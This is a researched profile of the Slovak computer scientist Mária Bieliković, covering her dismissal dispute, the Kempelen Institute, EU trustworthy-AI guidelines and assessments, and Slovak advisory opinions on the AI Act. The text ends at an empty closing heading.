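# Mária Bieliková on trustworthy AI, regulation and disinformation

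## From personalised web systems to an independent AI institute

Mária Bieliková is a Slovak computer scientist who studies how people behave on the web and what makes artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthy. She runs the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT), an independent research institute in Bratislava that she co-founded in 2020 after about thirty years at the Slovak University of Technology. She has published more than 200 peer-reviewed papers and worked on more than 50 research projects, leading most of them, according to *Maria Bieliková*, a profile by the Slovak innovation alliance SAPIE. She sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI and chairs Slovakia's advisory committee on AI ethics and regulation.

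The Slovak security company ESET helped found KInIT. ESET's foundation funds the science prize that Bieliková won in 2024, and the company's website published one of her main interviews.

### User models and recommender systems

Bieliková first thought of studying psychology but chose technical cybernetics. She then moved to computer science and wrote her master's thesis on expert systems (programs that apply rules gathered from specialists) for diagnosing diseases in hens, according to ESET Science Award's *Mária Bieliková*. Wikipedia's article *Mária Bieliková* dates her engineering degree to 1989, her doctorate to 1995 and her full professorship to 2005. In the early 1990s, the new web was giving people more information than they could sort through, and she has worked on that problem since. Her early answer was personalisation, and at the university she led a research group called Personalized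 Web.

On a personalised site, two people who open the same page may see different things. The software chooses what to show using a user model, which is a stored estimate of what a person knows, wants or likes, based on that person's behaviour. Suppose a student opens the chapter on loops on a site that teaches programming. The software starts with an estimate of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, that she understands loops. She gets the first exercise wrong, and the software moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards 0, to 0.4. A second wrong answer lowers it to 0.32. The designers have set the site to show a worked example before the next exercise when the estimate is below 0.35, so she now sees one. Three right answers in a row, each moving the estimate a fifth of the way towards 1, raise it to about 0.65, and the worked examples disappear.

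Real systems use more signals, such as clicks and time spent on a page, and better statistics, but they repeat the same steps. A recommender system is software that chooses what to show a person next, usually based on a user model. On the learning site it would pick the next exercise, and on a film service it picks the titles on the home screen.

It is hard to infer what people know or like from their behaviour. A student may fail an exercise because she misread it, and a viewer may click on a film because it was in the top left corner. Researchers at Bieliková's institute, KInIT, have measured something close to the second case. KInIT's *2025 Report* (2026) summarises RecGaze, a dataset built by tracking the eyes of 87 people as they chose films from carousels, the sideways-scrolling rows that streaming services use. Each person did three selection tasks and saw 40 carousel screens, and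 the team logged 3,477 interactions. People's eyes followed the "golden triangle" or F-shaped pattern familiar from other web pages, which favours the top and the left. A click therefore partly reflects an item's position, and a user model that treats every click as a sign of taste will make mistakes.

Bieliková used social networks to explain to Haraj, of Slovakia's international public radio, how even a good user model can serve a bad goal. An algorithm optimises a function that people choose, she said. If the owner wants to keep users on the platform, the algorithm picks up on the signals that stand for their emotions, and vulgar or expressive posts get the most reactions. The software does not understand that anything is wrong. In her view, the developers did not build social networks with malicious intent. The bad intentions "usually come later", when somebody sees the effect and keeps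 it because it makes money. Much the same technology can run a learning site and a network that spreads falsehoods, which may help to explain why a specialist in personalisation moved on to disinformation.

### The dispute at the faculty

Bieliková was dean of the university's Faculty of Informatics and Information Technologies for four years from 2015, according to ITAPA's conference profile *Mária Bieliková*. Ivan Kotuliak succeeded her in December 2019. On 9 January 2020 he dismissed her from her professorship with immediate effect, citing an anonymous report about students who had worked on the faculty's commercial contracts and received stipends for it, without the tax that comes with a regular employment contract. Bieliková was then a candidate in an academic senate election due a week later, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Internationally recognised IT expert fired from university*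 (2020).

Students, staff and foreign colleagues protested. Šimkovičová reported in *Fired professor accepted back to University* that the rector, Miroslav Fikar, said he was concerned to see a dismissal before the investigation had ended. On 14 January the parties met and issued a joint statement that Kotuliak would cancel the dismissal to ease tensions and that the university's controller would continue examining the complaint (quoted in Marusincova, 2020, *Tlačové vyhlásenie*, on the faculty's website). Bieliková in turn agreed to withdraw from the senate election.

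The compromise did not last. The election took place on 16 January, but the election commission declared it invalid. Bieliková told Hajčáková (2020) that this was the last straw, and that she could not return to a boss who had told the media he would fire her again. The Slovak Spectator (2020) reported that by the end of the month 31 employees were demanding Kotuliak's resignation and threatening to strike. Some did strike, until the pandemic interrupted them. In June the faculty lost two-thirds of its academic staff when it dismissed eight people and another 18 resigned in protest. The rector formally proposed Kotuliak's removal, according to McCormick's *A faculty in crisis at the Slovak University of Technology*.

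The two sides also disagreed about the faculty's taxes. In May the faculty, under its new dean, announced that it was filing amended tax returns for 2016 to 2018, at a cost of tens of thousands of euros (FIIT STU, 2020). Kotuliak said that the former management had "probably" erred, in a way that bordered on illegal employment. A complaint also went to the criminal authorities. According to the headline of a second release in June, FIIT STU's *Kvestor STU na včerajšom zasadnutí Správnej rady STU potvrdil potrebu podať opravné* (2020), the university's bursar had confirmed the need for new returns "because of" the error. But in the release itself he was quoted as speaking of "procedural caution", and said that for this reason the university would probably have to file. His words are closer to Bieliková's account than to the headline. She told McCormick that the bursar had never confirmed any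 mistake, that the audits had all been positive, and that the practice was older than her deanship and common at other universities. She denied knowing of any malpractice that she could have affected as dean, and called her dismissal illegal.

She appears to have gone to court over it. Slovak courts remove names from published rulings, but a judgment by the country's Supreme Court (Najvyšší súd SR, 2026) concerns a professor and former dean of this faculty who received her notice on 9 January 2020. In March 2023 a first-instance court found the dismissal invalid and awarded her three years of back pay. It held that the notice described no specific misconduct. The only concrete fact in the notice was that she had signed contracts with companies, which a dean may do, and the first two contracts predated her term. The court also took an audit of the university's accounts and a February 2020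 record by the university's controller as evidence that the faculty had followed the rules on stipends.

A regional court threw the case out in October 2024 without examining the merits, because she had sued the faculty, while her employer was the university. In February 2026 the Supreme Court annulled that decision and sent the case back, because the case law on faculties as employers had since changed. But in the newer case that the judges cited, the Supreme Court had let stand a decision to end a lawsuit against another university's faculty because the faculty lacked the capacity to be sued. She could therefore still lose on the same technical point, and as of the 2026 judgment no court had finally settled whether her dismissal was lawful. The judgment contains no criminal charge or conviction.

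### An institute outside the university

KInIT grew directly out of this break. Michaela Benedigová, who runs the communications agency Seesame, was helping Bieliková with crisis communication at the time. In a retrospective by KInIT, she recalls that the two began to discuss what Bieliková could build next. Bieliková took the idea to companies. Tatra banka, a large Slovak bank, called her within 24 hours to say yes. ESET's board and owner agreed after one presentation, and its chief operating officer, Palo Luka, thinks his company was "probably" the biggest supporter. Seesame and two technology firms, Innovatrics and Softec, also backed the institute, which opened on 9 September 2020 with entirely private funding.

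In *Kempelenov inštitút ako urýchľovač inovácií výskumného ekosystému*, Bieliková and Michal Kompan (2022) give two reasons for not starting a new centre inside a university. First, the way Slovak universities are run may not be flexible enough for new forms of work with industry. Second, until 2020 Slovakia had no independent institute that did basic research with private money, whereas Germany has more than a hundred institutes that mix private and public funding. Their closest model is the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), founded in 1988.

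KInIT is legally a non-profit association of legal entities. It is independent of universities and the state, but rather less so of business. KInIT's *About us* page lists seven current board members. Three, including Bieliková, work at the institute. The other four represent a majority held by donors, and are senior managers of ESET, Tatra banka, Innovatrics and Softec. ESET's chief executive, Richard Marko, chairs the board. Bieliková and Kompan consider the managers' presence a strength because their experience lets them check the institute's decisions.

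KInIT's researchers work with a company's staff in a joint team, and the institute tries to avoid delivering finished products to order. The team examines the data and the problem, then builds a prototype and improves it until it performs well enough. KInIT hopes the company will eventually set up its own research. In a typical small project from 2025, the team trained a model on past transactions and product use to predict which customers of the company Kros were about to end their subscriptions. The model reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.80, which means that, given one customer who left and one who stayed, it ranks the leaver as the greater risk about 80 per cent of the time. KInIT counted 45 collaborations with companies that year, but only six were long-term. The other 39 were trial projects and consultations, most of them under Hopero, a European programme that lets firms test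 AI before they invest in it.

KInIT also trains doctoral students jointly with the Brno University of Technology in Czechia, with mentors from foreign research groups or partner companies. The first three graduated in 2025.

By the end of 2025 KInIT had over 120 people, or 96.75 full-time equivalents, against 24 at the start. Its sources of income have changed even more than its size:

| Year | Basic funding, mainly donations | Grants | Industry |
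|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 91.6% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| 2022 | 75.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 49.2% | 33.8% | 17.0% |
| 2024 | 40.5% | 41.2% | 18.3% |
| 2025 | 24.4% | 58.7% | 16.9% |

These are KInIT's own figures for each source's share of its income. The founders had aimed for roughly a third from each. Donations fell to that level faster than they expected, but grants made up most of the difference, and industry's share has hardly changed since 2023. Some backers see a risk in this. Peter Morávek of Softec wants the institute to rebalance its income and be able to cope when a large project ends. He had in mind lorAI, a six-year European project on AI for settings where data or computing power is scarce, and KInIT's largest so far. Martin Kubík of Tatra banka thinks KInIT has yet to show it can renew a portion of its grants every year without strain.

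### Counting papers and paying for research

Bieliková set out her views on how science should work mostly in an interview with WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site. She said that society judges researchers mainly by how many papers they produce, which leaves little room for advising on policy. In 2025, after the interview, KInIT joined the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment, whose members promise to recognise other work besides publications. It published its *Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies CoARA action plan* (2026) the following March. The institute's list of key achievements for 2025 still features 20 papers at top venues and 3,739 citations, presumably because funders and recruits look for such numbers. The same annual report gives 56 accepted papers in its main text but 39 in its highlights.

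Bieliková wants researchers to ask ethical questions at the start of a project. She noted with approval that ethics statements have become a standard part of peer review in some fields, including language processing and recommender systems. KInIT has an ethics board and has employed philosophers and lawyers from the beginning. In her own practice, she said, problems with the data used to train a model emerge only after a team has finished a study and a company wants to use the result. She recommends being open about the data from the outset.

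She told the ESET Science Award that the whole field has a problem with replicating results and evaluating models, which is partly why her group builds shared datasets. KInIT researchers ran into the replication problem in 2025 when they tried to repeat earlier tests of TikTok's recommendations. The platform and its content had changed, some of the original studies were hard to follow, and the findings often held only for a short time.

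Bieliková argues that society should invest at least as much in studying what AI does to people as in the technology itself. Companies seldom support such research voluntarily on a large scale, because it "does not produce direct value". She calls for the public and private sectors to work together, and fears that the public sector "has no chance" without large companies. One concern is that a company has little reason to pay for evidence that its own product does harm. She did not say in the interview how researchers would stay free to publish such findings.

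Bieliková has been blunter about the Slovak state, whose support for institutes like theirs she and Kompan called weak and unsystematic in their 2022 article. They wrote that Slovakia spent 0.9 per cent of GDP on research and development, compared with 2.0 per cent in Czechia, and that up to 60 per cent of the country's best school-leavers in mathematics go abroad to study. Private spending on research and development was 0.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, one of the lowest rates in the EU according to DFKI. Bieliková and Kompan answer the objection that Germany can afford its institutes because it is rich by pointing to Bulgaria, whose government promised 100 million dollars over ten years to a new AI centre called INSAIT. KInIT's support from the education ministry in 2021 was a one-off payment worth about 7 per cent of its resources.

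Bieliková and Kompan are arguing for money for institutions like their own, and their comparisons show what other governments pay but not what they get in return. KInIT's accounts are better evidence for part of the case. Private donors were willing to start an institute, but most of the income behind its later growth came from grants. Of the 30 grant projects it worked on in 2025, 11 were funded by the EU's Horizon Europe and Digital Europe programmes and another 11 by Slovakia's recovery plan, which the EU also finances.

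## What trustworthy AI means and how products are assessed for it

Bieliková uses the term "trustworthy AI", which the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the EU expert group) defined in 2019. The Commission had set up the group in June 2018, and she was one of its 52 members, who included academics, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates. The Commission asked them for two reports: ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and policy recommendations for governments.

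### The definition

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018. The draft gave trustworthy AI two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, along with ten requirements. It treated obeying the law as part of ethical purpose. More than 500 comments arrived in six weeks, and many commenters objected that the draft blurred ethics and law. Blurring the two could let a company present its voluntary principles as a substitute for legal duties, which critics call ethics-washing. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group for the Commission, reports in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that a small legal task force went through the text to separate them.

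Under the final guidelines of 8 April 2019, trustworthy AI therefore has three components, and a system must meet all of them. It must be lawful, meaning that it complies with the rules that apply to it. It must be ethical, which includes respecting ethical principles even where the law does not require it. It must also be robust, both technically and in its social setting, because well-meant systems can still do harm. For example, a video site that steers people towards whatever makes them angry might be legal and run reliably but would still fail the ethical requirement.

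The guidelines then set seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises. In plain terms:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and somebody supervises the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the developer protects personal data and controls its quality and who has access to it.
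- **Transparency:** people know that they are dealing with AI and can get an explanation of its decisions.
- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is usable by people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the developer considers the effects on society, nature and future generations.
- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can seek redress.

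The guidelines also contained a list of questions to help developers check their own systems. The group ran out of time to test the questions before publishing them, so organisations tested them from June to December 2019. The revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), came out in July 2020 and has more than a hundred questions.

The group adopted the guidelines by consensus after nine meetings. Any member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. According to the first page, however, not every member agrees with every statement. Bieliková's membership therefore shows that she backed the framework as a whole. It is unclear which parts, if any, she wrote.

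### The missing red lines

Some of the strongest criticism came from inside the group. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After running workshops, they proposed several, including autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, identifying people by facial recognition, and AI systems that pose as humans. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that industry members then pressed to have the term removed, and the final text lists "critical concerns" instead. By their count, 23 of the 52 members came from companies and three from industry associations, compared with four ethics experts. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, called the group too industry-dominated.

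Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, a member who headed the industry association DigitalEurope, replied that the work had been balanced, according to an article reproduced in the Dukakis Institute's *Tech companies shaping the rules governing AI*. Outsiders cannot easily check her claim because the Commission refused to release the experts' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data (*How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*).

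Smuha's defence is more detailed. She argues that no single camp could impose its views because the group worked by consensus. That is true, but consensus also lets a determined camp block things, which is what Metzinger complained about. She adds that on some of the most heated questions, the members did not divide by employer. Klöver and Fanta's account supports her on one of them. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if a section on the long-term risks of very advanced AI stayed in, and the section shrank to a footnote.

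The guidelines do retain a general rule that developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form when no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, acknowledged that such cases can exist but said that no non-negotiable red lines remained. Because the guidelines are voluntary, the developer decides whether its own product is one of those cases. A list of banned uses would have left developers less discretion.

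In its second report, in June 2019, the group partly addressed its critics' objections. It asked governments to consider binding rules for the "critical concerns", and compulsory audits and advance checks for systems with a large effect on people's lives. It also called for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019), which described many of the group's other recommendations as vague. Metzinger himself still thought the ethics guidelines were the best of their kind in the world.

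### Whom to trust

In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger also called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The final guidelines partly address this objection by applying the term to the people and processes around a system as well as the system itself.

Bieliková's view is fairly close to his, though she has kept the term. In December 2024 she told Beňo (2024), in *Slovak computer scientist*, that trust "needs to be earned gradually". We usually trust people who are open and have no hidden agenda or bad intentions. She said AI systems have no agenda because they do not understand what they produce, but the people who sell and use them do have one. In KInIT's *The road to future AI is paved with trust*, she concluded that those who research, develop and deploy AI should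 be accountable for limiting its harms.

This works reasonably well for judging a company. A customer or an inspector can ask where the firm got its data, who answers for mistakes and how the product makes money, then check a year later whether the firm has kept its promises. But a company with good intentions can still sell a bad product, so Bieliková also asks for robustness, which she describes as not causing unintended harm.

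Robustness is harder to establish for the large models behind today's chatbots. She told Beňo that there is "no chance" of analysing all their training data, and that often nobody knows why a system gives a particular result. She therefore focuses on how people train, adapt and use the models. Testers can also measure how a model behaves, for example by giving it questions with known answers and comparing its error rates for different groups of people. These tests can expose faults, but they cannot rule out faults that nobody thought to test for.

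Many companies now buy their AI from outside suppliers and may know little about how it works. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI* (2026), Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud examined a Norwegian marketplace for used goods that had bought software to recommend products. Three researchers each assessed the software with ALTAI, the EU expert group's assessment list, and two of the marketplace's staff did a fourth assessment together. For transparency, one researcher's answers produced a score of zero and the other two researchers' answers produced about 3. The company's answers produced the highest score, about 4, although its senior staff could not answer several questions about how the software worked internally. Tokas and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful for starting a discussion but are not objective measurements. They think the list works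 best for systems that a firm builds itself or whose supplier is fully open.

### How KInIT runs an assessment

Researchers at KInIT had found other weaknesses in the list four years earlier. In *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Gavornik, Podroužek, Bieliková and three others (2022) wanted to keep the list as the core of an ethics assessment, a structured review of a particular product's ethical, social and legal risks. But they said its advice was too general. A developer who reads "Establish mechanisms to ensure fairness in your AI system" still does not know what to change.

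At KInIT, philosophers and lawyers lead the assessment, and the company's own AI team supplies knowledge of the product. They begin with the people the system affects, including those who never use it. They estimate how much the system could help or harm each group, and how aware of or sensitive to those effects the group is. A group that could lose a lot and knows little about it needs particular attention.

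Next they map where the data comes from, where it goes, and whether its use is appropriate at each point. The list only has a question about whether the team has considered privacy, and Gavornik and colleagues found that teams rarely identified specific problems from such questions. People may also object now to a company collecting public data from the internet, even if they did not mind a few years ago.

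The team then works through the list's questions and turns the answers into a table of risks. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, and adds a countermeasure. The paper gives part of the table for a facial recognition system:

| Risk | Most affected | Likelihood | Impact | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People have to submit to identification, without exceptions | People whom the cameras capture | 5 | 4 | Guidelines for installers, such as a separate ordinary entrance |
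| People do not know why the system is there | People whom the cameras capture; society | 4 | 4 | Explain the system before they enter the area |
| Staff rely too much on the machine | Operators; firms that integrate the system | 4 | 3 | Training on cases where recognition goes wrong |

The table also shows whether the company can act on each risk directly or only influence others. It can act directly on the second risk, but on the first it can only influence the firms that install its cameras. The company therefore cannot guarantee the countermeasure listed beside the highest scores.

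The scores are judgements, and another team might well choose different ones. Unlike with a general recommendation, though, somebody can later check whether the separate entrance exists. Gavornik and colleagues hope that specific commitments will make it harder for companies to pick only the least demanding principles ("ethics shopping") or to advertise superficial measures ("bluewashing"). They also want outside experts to take part, as KInIT's experts do. They had not worked out how to involve the people most affected, so in the example the people in front of the cameras might have no say in the scores.

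### A tool that reads dental X-rays

AI:Dental, made by the Slovak start-up AID, helps dentists interpret X-ray images and has an app for students. KInIT's *AI Dental* describes a series of workshops that KInIT's ethics team held with AID. Together they identified the groups the tool affects and discussed how to build an inclusive dataset with patients' informed consent. They used the EU expert group's list and a second method for assessing effects on human rights.

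Slosiarová, Mesarčík and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Trustworthy AI in dental care beyond Artificial Intelligence Act*. One of the four authors, Peter Jurkáček, gives AID as his affiliation, so the developer helped to describe the risks of its own product. The other three are from KInIT and do not include Bieliková. The paper does not name the tool, but the description matches AI:Dental.

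Four of the risks came up in the assessment itself. Most or all of the training images were from Caucasian patients, so the tool might work less well for others. Dentists in large, well-equipped clinics had more reason to adopt it than those practising alone, which could leave patients with unequal care. The system gave yes-or-no answers without a confidence level, which made dentists less willing to trust it. Older dentists in particular tended to reject it because they doubted its accuracy or were tired of new technology.

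Slosiarová and colleagues draw the other risks mainly from earlier research. Dentists may defer to the AI. The researchers found no proof of this in dentistry, but they cite a study in which clinicians read electrocardiograms more accurately with correct computer advice and less accurately with wrong advice. Patients may also struggle to give informed consent when neither they nor the dentist can see how the system reached its answer, and they may not know that developers train AI on their X-rays. Training also uses energy, though better prevention could save some by reducing visits to the dentist. Slosiarová and colleagues argue that the AI Act, then still a draft, would leave several of these problems unsolved. For example, it would make developers check their data for bias but would not help small practices that cannot afford the tool.

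The case is good evidence that an assessment can find specific problems, but the paper reports no changes by AID. KInIT wrote that the results would help "later on" with possible measures. The paper also does not compare the tool's accuracy for different groups of patients. AID could have measured accuracy on X-rays from patients unlike those in its training data, then collected more images or warned dentists about the tool's limits.

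### The AI Awards

A year later AI:Dental won the first AI Awards for trustworthy AI. Bieliková's institute runs the prize with the Hopero programme, in which the institute is a partner, and the Slovak commission she chairs, formally the Permanent Committee on Ethics and Regulation of AI (CERAI). According to KInIT's *AI Awards* (2023), Slovak developers and providers could enter until February 2024. A jury of commission members and Hopero representatives judged the entries in two rounds against the seven requirements. The winner received publicity and an expert evaluation of its system. ITAPA's *Announcement of the AI Awards* reports that the organisers see the prize more as a way to collect good examples than as a competition.

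More than two dozen applicants entered in 2024 and five reached the final. The committee chose AI:Dental for its effort to cover several of the requirements, according to KInIT's *AI AWARDS 2026* (2026). This reason concerns the company's approach more than the tool's accuracy. A jury can judge whether a company has thought about consent or made somebody responsible for errors, but it needs test results to know how often a tool misreads X-rays. KInIT's announcements mention no such tests and give no scores.

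The judges also had ties to some of the entrants. KInIT had already worked with AID on this product, and Juraj Podroužek, who led that work and co-wrote the dental paper, now chairs the awards' expert committee. Innovatrics, another finalist in 2024, is represented on KInIT's board. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a country as small as Slovakia, and these ties do not mean that the jury chose badly. But it is not clear from the announcements whether jurors with ties to an entrant step aside, and publishing a rule requiring this would make the result easier to trust.

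TrollWall AI, which detects and hides abusive comments, won in 2025 after a special prize in 2024. The 2026 winner, DAITABLE, makes a chatbot that analyses companies' energy use. Its AI writes out the steps of the analysis and separate software carries them out, so the AI does not produce the figures itself. Customers see the underlying data along with the recommendation, so they can check an answer without knowing what data the model was trained on.

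## Proposals for the EU AI Act and views on slowing AI down

### The Slovak commission

Slovakia's ministry for investment and informatization created the Slovak commission, also known as CERAI, to advise it on the ethical, social and legal questions that AI raises. The government had planned such a body partly to deal with liability for damage, according to *AI Strategies in Slovakia*, an overview by the law firm CMS. On 25 May 2021, the commission's members approved a statement of their principles, *Východiská a zameranie Stálej komisie pre etiku a reguláciu umelej inteligencie*. They called the commission an independent expert body, backed the EU's idea of trustworthy AI, and promised to give opinions on regulation and help prepare laws. Another of their projects was a public list of experts on AI ethics and regulation, according to a press digest by Monitora (2022).

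The commission can only advise. Its members discuss a text at their meetings and vote on it in writing afterwards (*per rollam*). They adopted their two main opinions on regulation, from 2022 and 2023, this way. Neither text includes a vote count or the members' names. SAPIE lists Bieliková as chair in an undated profile, but the dates of her term are unclear, so she may not have been chair when the commission adopted either opinion. Both opinions are the commission's positions and may differ from her own.

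It is also unclear how active the commission still is. In July 2025 the government created the unpaid advisory post of plenipotentiary for AI, whose tasks include starting expert discussions on responsible use. The post's statute, Vláda SR's *Štatút splnomocnenca vlády Slovenskej republiky pre umelú inteligenciu* (2025), does not mention the commission. But in MIRRI SR's *VÍZIA AI PRE SLOVENSKO*, dated 18 December 2025, the plenipotentiary, Radoslav Štefánek, and the ministry proposed strengthening the commission's mandate so that it could give opinions on national AI projects. They intended to examine the idea by mid-2026.

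The commission therefore existed at least on paper at the end of 2025. There is less evidence of its existence since then. In April 2026 the government set up a council for digital transformation and AI with more than 40 members. Vláda SR's *Štatút Rady vlády Slovenskej republiky pre digitálnu transformáciu a umelú inteligenciu* (2026) gives seats to ministries, employers, cities and universities, but not to the commission. The plenipotentiary attends without a vote. Liska's *Strategický prístup k AI v podmienkach Slovenskej republiky*, an undated ministry presentation, lists an "AI Ethics Board", which could be the commission under another name or a different body.

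### The 2022 opinion on the draft AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI mainly according to how people use it. It bans a few practices. Companies may sell a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, only if it meets requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The main duty for chatbots and some other systems is to tell people they are dealing with a machine. During the negotiations, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks.

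The opinion by CERAI (2022) on the bans and the high-risk list is dated 29 March 2022. The members worked from a compromise draft by Slovenia, which had led the negotiations between national governments. Some of the wording they backed was therefore already in the draft. For example, they agreed with a change that extended the ban on social scoring from public authorities to everyone. The table compares their proposals with the law the EU adopted in 2024.

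| Slovak commission, March 2022 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Define "subliminal techniques" as those that can weaken a person's ability to decide independently without the person realising | No definition, but Article 5 also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| Ban harmful manipulation by effect as well as by intent | Article 5 covers both |
| Count substantial economic harm and threats to fundamental rights, democracy or the rule of law | Article 5 requires "significant harm", which can be financial according to the preamble. It does not mention democracy, but Annex III lists systems meant to influence elections as high-risk |
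| Ban social scoring by anyone | Article 5 applies to public and private bodies |
| Drop the distinction between real-time and later biometric identification by police | Distinction kept: Article 5 bans real-time use with exceptions, and Article 26 sets looser conditions for later use |
| Treat biometric identification in "semi-public" spaces, where somebody controls access, as high-risk | Annex III covers remote biometric identification in general |
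| Treat deepfake generators as high-risk | Not in Annex III. Article 50 requires marking and disclosure |
| Require disclosure of machine-written text that appears to be human | Article 50 covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and exempts text that a person has reviewed and somebody takes editorial responsibility for |

The ban on manipulation is easier to enforce if it covers effects as well as intentions. Suppose a gambling app learns to send each player an offer when he is least able to resist, and some players lose their savings. The company can say that it only told the software to increase revenue. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, would have required an inspector to prove that the company meant to distort the players' behaviour. Under the final law, the inspector can rely on the effect on the players.

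The members would also have banned hidden manipulation that threatens democracy, even if nobody suffers a measurable loss. This could cover a campaign that slightly influences many voters. But a regulator would have to decide which kinds of persuasion endanger democracy, and a government could abuse that power against its opponents. Treating election systems as high-risk avoids some of this difficulty but leaves them legal.

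The members wanted police to get permission in advance for biometric identification, whether live or from recordings. For someone at a demonstration, it matters little whether the police learn her name on the spot or from a recording the next day. Under Article 26, police may ask for permission up to 48 hours after they start searching recordings. They do not need permission for the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime.

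The proposal on machine-written text came eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few politicians were thinking about the problem. Lawmakers adopted a narrower version. A news site must label an article it publishes straight from a model, but the rule on text does not apply to a student's essay or a private letter.

Similarities between the opinion and the law do not prove that the opinion influenced the law, because many governments, members of the European Parliament and campaign groups asked for similar changes. It could have done so through Juraj Čorba, who led Slovakia's negotiations on the Act and, according to his OECD profile, *Juraj Čorba*, worked at the ministry that the commission advises. But the final law leaves out or narrows the proposals that went most clearly beyond the draft, such as making deepfake generators high-risk.

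The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission could fine providers of those models only from August 2026. Under the 2024 text, Article 50 and the duties for the high-risk systems in Annex III were also due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Annex III duties, to December 2027 at the latest.

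Slovakia has been slow to organise its supervision of AI. In December 2025 it still had no separate AI law, and the trade inspectorate, the data protection office, the national security authority and the central bank shared oversight, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Slovakia*. The government now wants the ministry to coordinate supervision under a law due to take effect on 1 January 2027, as Teraz.sk's *Vláda* (2026) reported in August.

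### The 2023 opinion on generative AI

CERAI's *Stance on the Ethical Questions of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (20 June 2023) makes 13 recommendations on systems that generate text, images or sound. It calls for clear limits on where companies may deploy these systems and who may use them. It recommends that the law name children and other vulnerable groups and set rules for how companies must protect them. It also recommends that chatbots display a notice throughout the conversation that they are machines and may be wrong.

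The members thought one of the most serious problems was that people treat chatbots as human and that companies encourage them to. They cited press reports of suicides after conversations with chatbots, and a study in which people changed their moral judgements after reading a model's advice but denied that it had affected them. They also thought that users who carelessly ignore warnings should take some responsibility for the results. This is hard to reconcile with the concern about hidden influence, since people can hardly guard against an effect they do not notice.

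The members recommended that regulators be told where training data came from, and that companies not be allowed to refuse by claiming trade secrets. They also wanted companies to respect copyright, secure their systems, watch for misuse, and fairly pay the workers who label data and filter disturbing content. They called for generative AI to be placed in the high-risk category, with an assessment supervised by outside bodies before a system goes on the market and independent audits afterwards. They added that the category should take account of a system's purpose and area of use, which leaves it unclear whether a tool for writing birthday greetings would need the same assessment as one for medical advice.

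Lawmakers chose a different approach for general-purpose models. Their providers must document training and testing, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A model does not become high-risk just because it generates text, and no outside body has to approve it before release. Even for most uses in Annex III, developers may assess their own systems. The commission's proposal would have been considerably stricter.

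### The argument against a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The members of the Slovak commission credited the signatories with starting a public debate. But they thought a ban or temporary ban on training was "not an effective solution" and preferred binding rules for developers and users, along with more research on security and social effects. CERAI also objected to sensational coverage of artificial minds and human extinction, which it thought distracted the public and politicians from harms already happening.

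Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply that the commission wanted systems assessed when they enter the market, after training is over. If a model can help somebody attack computer networks, for example, it is already on the developer's servers by then, and a thief could copy it. A pause would take effect earlier. The open letter's signatories also asked for outside audits, ways to identify synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research, so they were not asking governments to ignore present problems. The commission's alternative also took time, as the rules for general-purpose models began to apply more than two years after its opinion.

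The opinion does not explain why a pause would fail, but one strong practical reason is that every leading developer would have to join, and somebody would have to check that none was training in secret. No leading laboratory announced such a pause in 2023. This is a stronger objection to a voluntary pause than to one that governments agree on and inspect.

The commission gave no evidence that talk of extinction pushes out concern about present harms. The AI Act is a counterexample, though only one. Lawmakers finished it when the debate about extinction was most intense, and they added duties on systemic risk but kept the rules on manipulation and deepfakes. In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, combined the two concerns. HNonline.sk's *OSN žiada okamžitú reguláciu AI kvôli „existenčným rizikám“ pre ľudstvo* (2026) reports that he called the race to build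 more powerful AI a fundamental shift towards greater existential risks "for every area of our lives". He seems to have meant more than extinction, but the commission's distinction between serious present harms and sensational future ones is harder to make than it was in 2023.

### Bieliková's own views

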